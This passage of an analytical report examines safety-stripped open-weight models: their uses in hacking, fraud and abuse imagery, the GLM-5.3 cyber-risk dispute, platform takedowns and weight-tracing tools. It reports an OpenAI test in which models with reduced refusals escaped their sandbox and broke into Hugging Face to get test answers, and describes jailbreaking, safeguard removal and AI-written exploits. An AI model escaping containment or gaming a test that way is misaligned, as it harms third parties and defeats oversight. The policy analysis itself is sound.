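10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers programs designed for hacking, fraud or malware (malicious software), and content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous and had no category for harmless applications, so a program that uses a safety-stripped model to summarise invoices would count as ambiguous at best.

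The size of the malicious group therefore can't be read as the number of criminal tools. There are 266 cybersecurity tools and malware generators in total. Even if all of them were in the malicious group, at least 145 of its members would do something else, which under the definition could include sexual or abusive chat. Some of the 266 probably also have legitimate users, since companies pay people to test their defences with hacking tools. As with the counts of models, nobody checked the automatic sorting by hand.

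Few of these applications seem to be popular. Together they have about 11,600 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects, or an average of about seven each. The 109 applications built on one producer's models have 4,264 stars, and the others average fewer than five each. One developer offers a hacking assistant with 201 stars and a malware generator with 25. For both, the developer added instructions, tools and an interface to an existing safety-stripped model, with no new work on the model itself.

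Star counts can greatly understate use, though. Of the 1,643 applications, 110 mention Telegram, a messaging service where people can use a model by messaging a bot, without installing anything or seeing the code. A bot with thousands of users could therefore have no stars.

Developers published about 30 new applications using modified models a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the automated removal tool appeared, so the later surge in new models can't have started it. 10a Labs links the rise to easier access. One family of models is used in 499 of the applications, or 30 per cent, mainly because the Ollama registry offers it ready to use.

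All of this code is public, and someone running a fraud has little reason to publish theirs. The count also misses many applications in Chinese and Japanese, because GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search.

### Criminal services and forums

Lin and colleagues went through seven directories of AI tools and identified the models behind 188 web applications that were already running. Of these, 52 (28 per cent) used an uncensored model. One of the 52 reportedly has more than 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. If 14,000 users paid, it would bring in about $280,000 a month.

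The paper covers sexual role-play, sexual storytelling, hacking and writing malicious code, although its title refers to cybercrimes. Sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries, so much of this trade may be legal. Lin and colleagues also count models that never had safeguards, so some of the 52 services may run on unmodified models.

Their evidence from three underground forums is more closely tied to crime, but there is less of it. They found 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly for sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members also taught newcomers to build their own substitutes for the malicious chatbots that criminals sell, and shared scripts for doing so. An earlier study they cite examined 212 malicious AI applications and identified eight models behind such services.

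A threat analyst at the security company Halcyon expected criminals to build their own malicious AI tools after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Attackers who used to buy malicious chatbots, jailbreak prompts or stolen access keys could download the model instead. If they do, advertisements will become a worse guide to how many people use these tools.

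Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. Some had got the model to explain how to get around its own limits. But Baker said that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found wasn't very good, and that few attackers yet had the skill to use AI on a large scale. The forum posts are better evidence of interest than of damage, and they describe jailbreaking the original model rather than using a copy with its safeguards removed.

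### Abuse images

Harm is best documented for synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The main source is the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to get it removed. According to Casper's account of its findings, offenders still prefer open models for making these images because the software runs offline on their own devices, where moderation and detection are unlikely. Casper considers this one of the first areas where AI is doing widespread and devastating harm.

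The evidence is better for abuse images than for fraud, partly because the images are themselves illegal, so analysts can find and count them without having to show any later harm. A fraudulent email does harm only if somebody believes it, and investigators may never connect the loss to the email. The foundation's conclusion is also about what offenders generally prefer, so it doesn't depend on tracing each image to a particular model.

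Saxe argued, without measurements, that a provider's logs deter hackers. The foundation's finding about offenders' reasons concerns a different crime, but it suggests that some people choose a downloaded model because nobody is monitoring them.

This evidence shows less about how much of the harm comes from modification. Casper uses "open models" for both image generators as their developers released them and versions that other people have retrained, and gives no breakdown. The large counts of modified models on Hugging Face don't help, because they cover language models. Language models can also produce illegal material, and Lin and colleagues report that some of the sexual role-play they found involved children.

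### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Evidence about hacking is much more contested. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it, several commentators warned about what might happen if criminals got a model that good. By the end of August, those warnings could be roughly tested, because anyone could download GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in laboratory tests of exploit-writing.

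Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in a post that the warnings were turning out to be wrong. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) dates the post to 6 October, a little over a month after the weights came out. Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, with more attacks but of a familiar kind.

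Later that month, developers disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, where companies store their code. People began calling the month "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that specialists who respond to security breaches were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suspended withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

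On 30 October, Lambert partly revised the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert still largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and accepted that "fine" was too mild a word for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. Lambert also gave some AI safety researchers more credit for describing a new era of instability in reasonable terms. Lambert now distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder, which had happened, and public infrastructure failing, which had not.

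Critics had told Lambert that nobody in the field ever predicted a true disaster, and Lambert replied with quotations. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, had said in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". So at least one prominent person did predict a disaster. But Lambert had also called the warnings falsifiable, and most of them can't be falsified, at least not within a month. Anthropic's warning gives no date or threshold, and because it says only "could", it is compatible with almost any outcome.

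The October disclosures don't settle the question either, because a disclosed flaw may never have been exploited, and often a defender found it first. Fasano and colleagues report that the security teams to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. With so many people using AI to search for flaws, disclosures would have risen sharply even if no criminal had downloaded GLM-5.3.

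Disclosure can also help attackers, as the research group Epoch AI showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and four co-authors, 2026). Mozilla publishes corrections to the code of its Firefox browser before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a correction, identify the flaw and exploit it in the meantime. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 try this on six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out.

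GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six. It built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

The $1,000 figure excludes most of the work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox project, or at least $17,000 per version, including preliminary tests and a realistic practice environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay some of that cost. The six successes also weren't independent, since the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The researchers spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome without producing a working attack.

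No provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's own. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but they say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. Because the companies that could have monitored the model did not stop it, an attacker would have gained less than usual by running it offline.

Lambert used the experiment to illustrate how many things have to go right for an attacker, who must still get people to visit the page. That is a fair point, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. But their result makes the quiet weeks harder to interpret, because for most of September and October a patient attacker with a modest budget could probably have used a free model to break into Firefox users' computers. Either hardly anyone did this, or some people did and nobody traced the attacks.

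### Why investigators often can't identify the model

It can be hard to trace an attack to a particular model, as a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI agent that got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Although the company had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, it couldn't tell which model the agent ran on, or even whether it was a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

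Five days after the Hugging Face breach was disclosed, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their refusals reduced and the usual filters switched off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw that let them out. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

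OpenAI could identify the models because the activity had started on its own network, where its security team noticed it. If a stranger had run an open-weight model on private hardware, no company would have had records from the attacker's side. Hugging Face's log recorded what the attacker did on its machines, but two models given the same job may well issue much the same commands, so investigators probably couldn't identify the model from the log alone. They would be even less likely to learn from it whether somebody had removed the model's refusals beforehand.

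A hypothetical example shows how this affects the public record. Suppose attackers use an open-weight model in 20 incidents, and investigators have a 5 per cent chance of tracing each one to the model. The chance that they fail to trace any single incident is 0.95, so the chance that they trace none of the 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The table gives the chance of tracing none in other cases.

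| Chance of tracing each incident | 5 incidents | 20 incidents | 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

If each incident has a 5 per cent chance of being traced, the chance that none is traced falls below 5 per cent only once there have been 59 incidents. If only half of the successful investigations become public within a month, the chance of no public report one month after 20 incidents rises from 36 to 60 per cent. These figures assume that incidents are independent, but a single seized computer might expose a dozen at once, which makes it more likely that investigators find either many or none.

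If investigators can trace at least a few per cent of attacks, a month without a public attribution is fairly strong evidence that there weren't hundreds of attacks, but only weak evidence that there weren't a couple of dozen. Nobody knows what percentage they can trace, though it is probably lowest for the most careful attackers, who may also do the most damage per attack.

This weakens only part of Lambert's case. If GLM-5.3 had crippled hospitals or power grids, people would have noticed without knowing which model was to blame. Lambert can therefore say with confidence that no such collapse had occurred by the end of October, but not how often criminals were using the model. Anyone who blames GLM-5.3 for Black October has the same problem. Even identifying who carried out an attack may not help much, because it doesn't tell investigators which models the attackers used.

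### Defensive uses

Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate OpenAI's models while they were still unidentified. It had first tried to analyse the attack log with hosted models, but their filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

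Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Offline attackers want the same privacy that protected the victim in this case.

The company advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers can also give known defenders a less restricted version while keeping the safeguards for everyone else. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme like this after the break-in. Smaller organisations may find it harder to join, and few people will apply in the middle of an attack.

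GLM-5.2 is not a safety-stripped model. Hugging Face described it only as open-weight, and the released version had refused none of the hacking tasks in SaferAI's tests. The episode is good evidence that defenders benefit from a capable model that they control and that rarely refuses. It is weaker evidence that they benefit from removing safeguards, though a defender whose only available model refused would have a reason to remove them.

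People disagree about how far defensive uses make up for criminal ones. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, which Papadatos of SaferAI calls overstated. Delangue's argument applies better to finding and fixing flaws, where one repair protects every user who installs it, than to cleaning up after a break-in, which has to be done for each victim. Cisco has released open-weight models meant for finding flaws in code. Security teams with access to Mythos Preview had a head start of several months on everyone who had to wait for GLM-5.3.

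### Marginal risk

Some crimes committed with modified models would have happened anyway, so even a perfect count of them wouldn't measure how much harm the models cause. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond the harm people could already do with other tools.

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters write their emails with a safety-stripped model and 50 of them succeed. If 48 of those would have succeeded anyway, using a hosted model or writing the emails themselves, the modified model added two successful frauds. Researchers who counted its users would report 1,000, and police who traced every successful fraud would report 50. The figure of two is the hardest to obtain because it depends on what the fraudsters would have done without the modified model.

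How much GLM-5.3 helps an attacker also depends on what they could do without it. Ament and colleagues point out that exploiting a published correction used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to a leading model. GLM-5.3 adds a great deal compared with that, but less for an attacker who can already jailbreak a hosted model of similar ability. Barry's comparison showed that hosted models had such abilities months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The weights made those abilities available for the first time without an account, logs or the risk of a ban.

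Removing a model's safeguards can add risk beyond that of the original model, but for hacking the added risk now looks small. Ament and colleagues met no refusals from GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it, so a copy without safeguards would have made their attack no easier. Modification matters more where models capable of a task still reliably refuse to do it.

Abuse images are probably the clearest case of high marginal risk. Offenders choose open models to avoid moderation, so a hosted service that screens requests is a poor substitute. By contrast, removing a chatbot's safeguards adds almost nothing to the risk of ordinary email scams, since any model that writes business letters can write the scam email.

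Some commentators have concluded that denying attackers access to capable models is no longer worth much effort. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that offensive abilities can't be limited to benign users. Saxe also wants the debate to move beyond denying access, but expects open-weight models to help attackers find unknown flaws in private and run long confidence frauds with little supervision. The two positions are compatible if comparable models are already public, because withholding one more would then achieve little, but neither shows that the total harm is small.

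The marginal risk of a release such as GLM-5.3's is hard to estimate by comparing attacks before and after it, because hosted models improved over the same months, more companies were using AI to look for flaws, and criminals were learning to use the tools they already had. A rise in attacks after August 2026 could have come from any of these.

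## What happens when platforms remove modified models

Hugging Face sometimes takes down modified models that add to the harm people can do. The effect of a takedown depends mostly on how many copies exist and how many of them the platform can find.

### Hugging Face's policy and the October removal

Hugging Face's rules cover hacking fairly broadly. They ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. They also ban content meant to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas adds that Hugging Face can remove models outside its list of banned content, case by case, if it sees a new kind of risk.

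It is unclear whether this covers a model modified only to stop refusing requests. Stokel-Walker points out that someone who strips out safeguards hasn't necessarily designed the model for attacks. Because the rule depends on what a model is designed for, the uploader's description becomes the main evidence. GitHub takes a similar approach to AI tools for sexual abuse material and extremist propaganda. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* says that GitHub judges a project in context, including how the owner has configured and marketed it.

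In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later the same account still offered several models described as "unrestricted" or "abliterated", including another version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader said refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Other accounts openly marketed models for attacks. The makers of one said they had tested it by making it write working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes, which seems to conflict with a ban on generating malicious code. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others.

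Perhaps nobody had reported the others. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion, so everyone, including the uploader, can see the complaint and has time to save the files. If Hugging Face was instead reacting to the model's name, uploaders will presumably learn to choose less conspicuous names.

### The deepfake findings

Hugging Face's policy is much clearer on deepfakes than on hacking models, since it forbids sexual content created without explicit consent. That makes deepfake tools a better test of enforcement, because Hugging Face can argue about what a hacking model is for.

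In July 2025, after journalists sent it links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, Hugging Face removed some of the models but didn't ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was hosting more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress. Each tool is a small add-on file that adapts an image generator to one person's likeness, and none had an age check. The article also reported that most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their content was gone.

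Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, examined a different part of Hugging Face: "Spaces", free demonstrations that people publish to run a model in the browser. The researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used GLM-5.2 to read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent of these checked their output, and none checked users' requests. Seven of the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces undressed a computer-generated person when asked plainly. The researchers tested only these nine models, and Hugging Face has about 2.9 million, so the result does not support the claim by Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, that it applies to a majority of the site's models.

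Bouchaud and Semenzin then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of generating an image. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73 per cent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent were attempts to undress or sexualise a person in the picture, and 6.7 per cent, or about 53, concerned a minor.

The researchers call the 73 per cent a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. But it may not be one, because they counted requests, and someone who got an error may well have reworded the request and tried again. People with ordinary photographs may also have gone to a better-known tool. Still, about 650 attempts in a week to undress or sexualise someone is a lot for a tool nobody had promoted.

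Spaces run on Hugging Face's infrastructure, so the platform could see all of this, unlike offline use. It could filter and review requests, much as Anthropic does. The lack of moderation there is harder to excuse than a failure to catch every uploaded file.

### Where people would draw the line

The developer of the automated removal tool regards safeguards as "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing them merely turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article, reports that the developer also claims most demand for such models comes from legitimate research. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the 10a Labs survey of applications can't settle it because it had no category for harmless applications.

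Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he objects to offering the modified models to everyone. He wants "some conversations" with Hugging Face about it, though he also told Transformer that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, and points out that whoever releases a model loses control of it.

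Andrew Arditi, whose work on refusal made abliteration possible, feels "a bit torn". According to 何, Arditi wants a middle way between models that developers control completely and models with almost no limits left. He also wants research into how to customise a model without removing every safeguard.

A model that stopped refusing in only one field would suit many lawful users. Someone paid to test a company's defences needs a model that writes exploits, but doesn't need it to explain nerve agents. Abliteration doesn't produce a model this selective, because it weakens refusals of every kind. If makers could produce these narrower models, a hub could allow them and remove the rest. It would still need a way to check that uploads matched their descriptions.

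### Labels, files, tests and gates

The easiest way to find modified models is to search their names and descriptions. This works because uploaders want people to find their models, but it fails once they have a reason to hide them. About 30 per cent of the candidates that 10a Labs found by searching were neither safety-stripped models nor anything closely related, so a platform that deleted every match would delete thousands of unrelated repositories.

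A platform can instead compare files. It computes a hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the file, and blocks any upload with the same hash as a file it has removed. This reliably catches exact copies. But repackagers convert models to other formats or precisions, which changes the hash.

Hashes can also help people get around a removal. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how volunteers re-uploaded models that another hub had deleted. Users could find the new copies on Hugging Face by entering a deleted model's name, old link or hash on a separate website.

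A platform could also test a model by sending it harmful requests and counting refusals. This doesn't depend on labels, but it takes computing time for every upload and often gives an ambiguous result. For example, the unmodified GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. A platform that judged models by compliance alone would have to remove some developers' official releases. The test also doesn't show what a model was designed for, which is the criterion in Hugging Face's rule on hacking.

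The remaining GLM-5.3 version from the October case is gated, which means users must accept conditions before they can download it. A gate may deter some casual users and show that the others agreed to the terms, but anyone who gets through can upload the files elsewhere without one. Uploaders who gate everything would also be harder for researchers to study. Bouchaud and Semenzin, for example, left gated and private Spaces out of their audit.

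### Tracing a copy from its weights

A renamed and compressed copy still has nearly the same weights as the model it came from. In 2026, researchers published several methods that use this similarity to trace copies, and the results are better than the earlier difficulties with tracing would suggest.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads a small sample of a model's weights over the internet. The tool uses each weight table's role and layer to choose which positions to sample, so it reads the same positions in every model of the same shape. It scores how closely two samples match, where 1 means they are identical apart from overall size and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. For this test, the tool read 149 megabytes of a 4.4-gigabyte file.

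The same sampling works on merged models. Merging roughly averages the parents' weights, including the sampled ones, so the tool can solve for the proportions of each parent that best reproduce the sample. For one merge whose maker had published the proportions, the tool's estimates were within 0.011 of them.

Such a tool could plausibly cover a whole hub, because it checks each model against a reference set of 37 foundation models instead of against every other model. Reading a model with 7 billion weights takes about two minutes, so a thousand parallel connections could read 2.9 million models of that size in about four days. At 1.5 megabytes each, the stored samples would take up about 4.4 terabytes, twice the size of Ergo's 16-bit download. More than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face are listed without a parent, so a scan would fill in many of the parent models that uploaders leave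 out.

Other tracing methods cope less well with compression:

| Method | After quantization | After other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled weights (Bin Adil and Aamir) | 0.998 for a 4-bit copy | Recovers merge proportions |
| Direct weight comparison (*From Representations to Computational Trajectories*) | Can't read one common compressed format | Loses almost all similarity after pruning |
| Likely next words on 250 questions (*TokenPrint*) | 0.92 at 8 bits, 0.82 to 0.85 at 4 bits | Not compared here, but two different models can score up to 0.81 |
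| Deliberately embedded marks (*ForgetMark*) | Not compared here | Some fade quickly when the model is merged |

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that models in the compressed format could not be compared directly because their weights are stored in an incompatible form. Bin Adil and Aamir avoid this problem, at least for the format most common on home computers, by first converting the sampled weights back to ordinary numbers. Pruning, which deletes parts of a model to make it smaller, is a more serious obstacle because the deleted information is gone.

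*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) identifies copies of a model by comparing the words that models tend to produce. At 4-bit precision, which many people use at home, the lowest score for a true copy is only 0.01 above the highest score for two different models. Developers can also plant a mark in a model before releasing it. The mark in *ForgetMark* (2026) survives merging better than two earlier kinds, but further fine-tuning gradually erases it.

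### From ancestry to a takedown

A platform needs to know more than where a model came from. An ancestry test will correctly show that a Qwen model with its safeguards removed and one that a company has trained on invoices both descend from Qwen.

To remove copies of a particular modified model, the platform has to tell them apart from copies of the original. Bin Adil and Aamir report that models fine-tuned from the same original can have similarity scores of 0.99 or higher with one another, so a score of 0.998 isn't enough to show which of two closely related models somebody compressed. Their tool reports a tie in some such cases. It might work better to subtract the original's weights and compare only the changes. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Witness Overlap* that separate fine-tunings of the same original usually change its weights in quite different directions.

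The method uses that pattern to work out which of two related models came first. Two descendants lie in different directions from their parent, but from either descendant, the parent and the other descendant lie in roughly the same direction. In tests on 176 language models, the method picked the parent correctly in 95.3 per cent of decisions when it had a third member of the family for comparison. A platform could use this to find the upload from which the others derive, but it would first have to know that the models were related.

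Li and colleagues also ran an existing test that detects related models from their answers alone, not their weights. It found 146 of 160 related pairs (91 per cent) and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs, so 99.3 per cent of the pairs it flagged were related.

That precision wouldn't carry over to a search of a whole hub. Suppose a platform looks for ten hidden copies of one model among 2.9 million. At the same rates, it would find about nine of them but also flag about 1,200 unrelated models, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The false-alarm rate is estimated from a single mistake, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Checking only models with the same internal layout would help a great deal, but a person or a second test would still have to confirm each match.

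Bin Adil and Aamir found no false alarms in 107 comparisons at their reporting threshold, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.8 per cent. They consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, and their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which describes another test of shared ancestry, likewise warns that a score is not a legal finding and recommends combining it with release records and human review.

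An uploader who expects tracing can try to defeat it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite successful attacks on methods people had thought robust, and they don't claim to catch someone determined to evade detection. Comparing weights also can't detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate an old one's answers. But most people who convert models for strangers have so far had no reason to disguise them, so even a test that can be beaten would probably find a large share of today's copies.

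### How many copies survive

Finding the copies of a model matters because the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one will survive removal. Suppose a hub has an 80 per cent chance of removing each copy, independently of the others. With three copies, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. With ten, it is 89 per cent. In general, with *n* copies and a chance *r* of removing each, it is 1 − *r*ⁿ.

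| Chance of removing each copy | 3 copies | 10 copies | 73 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 14% | 40% | 98% |
| 99% | 3% | 10% | 52% |

Three copies is close to the average, counting the original upload and its repackaged versions. The last column, with 73 copies, represents a model as popular as the Mistral-based one that a commercial service commissioned. Even a platform that catches 99 out of 100 copies would probably miss at least one of the 73.

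Tracing changes this because the removals are no longer independent. Once the platform has identified one copy, it can use it to look for the rest. In an extreme case, tracing finds every copy of a model 80 per cent of the time and none the other 20 per cent. Each copy still has an 80 per cent chance of removal, but the chance that any survive is 20 per cent, whether there are three copies or 73.

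Copies outside the hub make removal less effective, because Hugging Face cannot remove them. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five other hubs. If that third is as easy to trace as the rest, about 46 per cent of models would survive somewhere even with the tracing just described (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2). Hubs could reduce this share by exchanging samples of the models they have removed. But they cannot remove copies on people's own disks, and one person with the files and a new account can start the spread again.

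However, a model that survives on a stranger's disk is much harder to get than one that comes up in a search, and a beginner may not know it exists. Woodward's distinction applies here because removal does little to stop a skilled attacker but can reduce the number of people who can get such a model without effort.

The original model also stays up, and anyone can strip its safeguards again. Doing this to a small model takes so little skill and computing that deleting copies may achieve almost nothing. Takedowns should matter more for a model the size of GLM-5.3, which takes more computing to strip, and most for a model that someone has trained in new harmful skills.

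### Acting on the large repackagers

Three accounts made about half of all repackaged copies, so they are an obvious place to intervene. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs calls repackagers the narrowest point in the supply chain. Based on its figures, removing those three accounts could reduce the average number of repackaged copies per original from 2.4 to 1.1.

One of the three, the second-largest repackager, disappeared from Hugging Face along with all 936 copies it had published, after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't explain why, and the owner may have left voluntarily. It says the 936 copies persist elsewhere but gives no evidence that anyone checked. Other accounts' conversions of the same originals may well remain, along with whatever people had downloaded. Counting how many of those originals still had a compressed copy would have directly measured what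 a removal achieves, which is rarely done.

How much enforcement harms lawful users depends on whether the platform removes particular models or closes whole accounts. The table shows the estimated effect of closing accounts, based on the share of each account's output that 10a Labs classed as safety-stripped.

| Repackager | Copies of safety-stripped models | Other models that would go too |
|---|---|---|
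| Largest | 2,905 | About 730 |
| Second-largest, already gone | 936 | About 330 |
| Third-largest | 364 | More than 25,600 |
| A group converting models for Apple computers | 218 | About 270 |

The figure for the third-largest account is based on its total number of models, because the share 10a Labs gives for it doesn't match 10a Labs's own counts. The other shares may be wrong too, so the remaining figures in the last column are rough. But closing the third-largest account would clearly remove too much, with about 70 ordinary models lost for each modified one. Many of these conversions make it possible to run an ordinary model on a home computer.

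Removing only the modified copies would avoid most of that loss. Hugging Face could also ask the large repackagers to decline models with certain labels. The second-largest repackager found its models by searching for such labels, so it could have used the same search to exclude those models. The largest runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions, and a rule there might reach many of the people who ask for conversions.

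New repackagers could take over, though. The largest account averaged about 110 copies a month with a partly automated process, which others could adopt if there were enough demand. They would have to build up the same following, and until then people would find fewer ready-made versions. Removal therefore seems worth the small effort, but platforms would probably have to keep doing it.

Removal would also hurt people who use modified models lawfully. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) urges security teams to run their own open model, as Hugging Face did after its July break-in. That model was unmodified, so removing every safety-stripped copy wouldn't have affected it. If developers strengthen the refusals in their open models, more defenders will need either a modified version or permission to use a less restricted one.

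### Paying for access to a safety-stripped model

Some companies run safety-stripped models on their own servers and charge for access. 10a Labs reports that the service that commissioned the Mistral-based model offers 144 models, including "uncensored" ones and mainstream ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its basic uncensored model costs 20 cents per million input tokens. SC Media reports that another company sells access to a modified GLM-5.3 through a web page or an API. For people who can't afford the hardware to run such a large model, a service like this may be the only practical way to use one.

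Monitoring is possible again here because every request passes through the company's computers. The company selling GLM-5.3 advertises audits, separate access keys for each project and rules that customers can set for themselves, but it also promises "zero retention by default" on its website. These controls help customers supervise their own staff much more than they help the company supervise its customers, because without stored conversations it can't look back for patterns across many requests. It could still screen each request as it arrives and close a paying customer's account.

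The company's co-founder told TechCrunch that it aims to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers, while critics warned of misuse, according to SC Media. Both defensive use and misuse are plausible, and the company can learn how common each is more easily than any model hub can. A careful attacker would probably avoid the company's service and run the model on a rented server. People without the skill or money to run the model themselves are the most likely to use the service for harm, and monitoring would have the best chance of catching them.

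### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia, a much larger company, is buying Hugging Face and will soon control these decisions. Stokel-Walker thinks this makes it more important whether the platform follows its own policy. Nvidia can easily afford more moderators and a scan of every upload, and it has more to lose from a scandal than Hugging Face does on its own. But it also sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, so it gains when more people use those models, and strict moderation could drive some users to other hubs.

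Distrust of the new owner could have the same effect. Some people already keep private archives of open-weight models in case the originals disappear. One such archive, a file-sharing site described in Korean reporting, held mostly abliterated models. If Nvidia began removing modified models in large numbers, more people would probably save copies before they were deleted.

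## What licences, laws and release rules can reach

Hugging Face's rules cover only what it hosts. Licences and laws can in principle apply to a model anywhere, but to enforce one, somebody has to notice the breach and find out who committed it.

The original developer is the easiest party to hold to a rule because it is nearly always a known company with money to lose, but it can do little about a model it has already released. The person who modifies the model may be a hobbyist using a pseudonym. A platform is easy to find but controls only what it hosts. Ordinary laws on hacking or fraud apply to a user who commits a crime with the model, but that user is usually the hardest party to identify. Tse and colleagues treat as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies a released model for harmful purposes.

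### Licences

A licence is the developer's permission to use the weights, on certain conditions. The MIT licence, originally a software licence, has almost none. Anyone may use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3 with 320 billion weights, under this licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Someone who strips the refusals from either model and uploads the result with the notice intact hasn't broken the licence.

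Meta's licence for Llama forbids uses such as developing weapons and writing malicious code. For Llama 3.2, it also forbids removing the model's safety measures, so a person who abliterates that model breaks the licence even if they never use the result. Llama models, some of them under older terms, were still the source of 30 per cent of the modified models that 10a Labs counted.

Only Meta can enforce Meta's licence, and it can't enforce it against an offline user it doesn't know exists. It can see modified copies that people upload to a hub, and it could ask the hub to remove them. To go further, it would have to identify the account's owner, who may live in another country, and sue over a model it gave away. Its legal basis is also uncertain, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights that a computer set during training. If it doesn't, Meta can rely on the licence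 only as a contract, and someone who got the files from a stranger may never have agreed to it. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that use restrictions often disappear when people re-upload modified models.

Commercial terms are easier to enforce, because large companies sell their products in public and have lawyers who read licences. Some new licences for Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to a joint report by two committees of the US House of Representatives (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Restrictions on use also work best on large companies, which were already unlikely to write ransomware. These restrictions do give a hub a clear reason to remove a modified copy when the developer complains.

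### What the EU requires of developers

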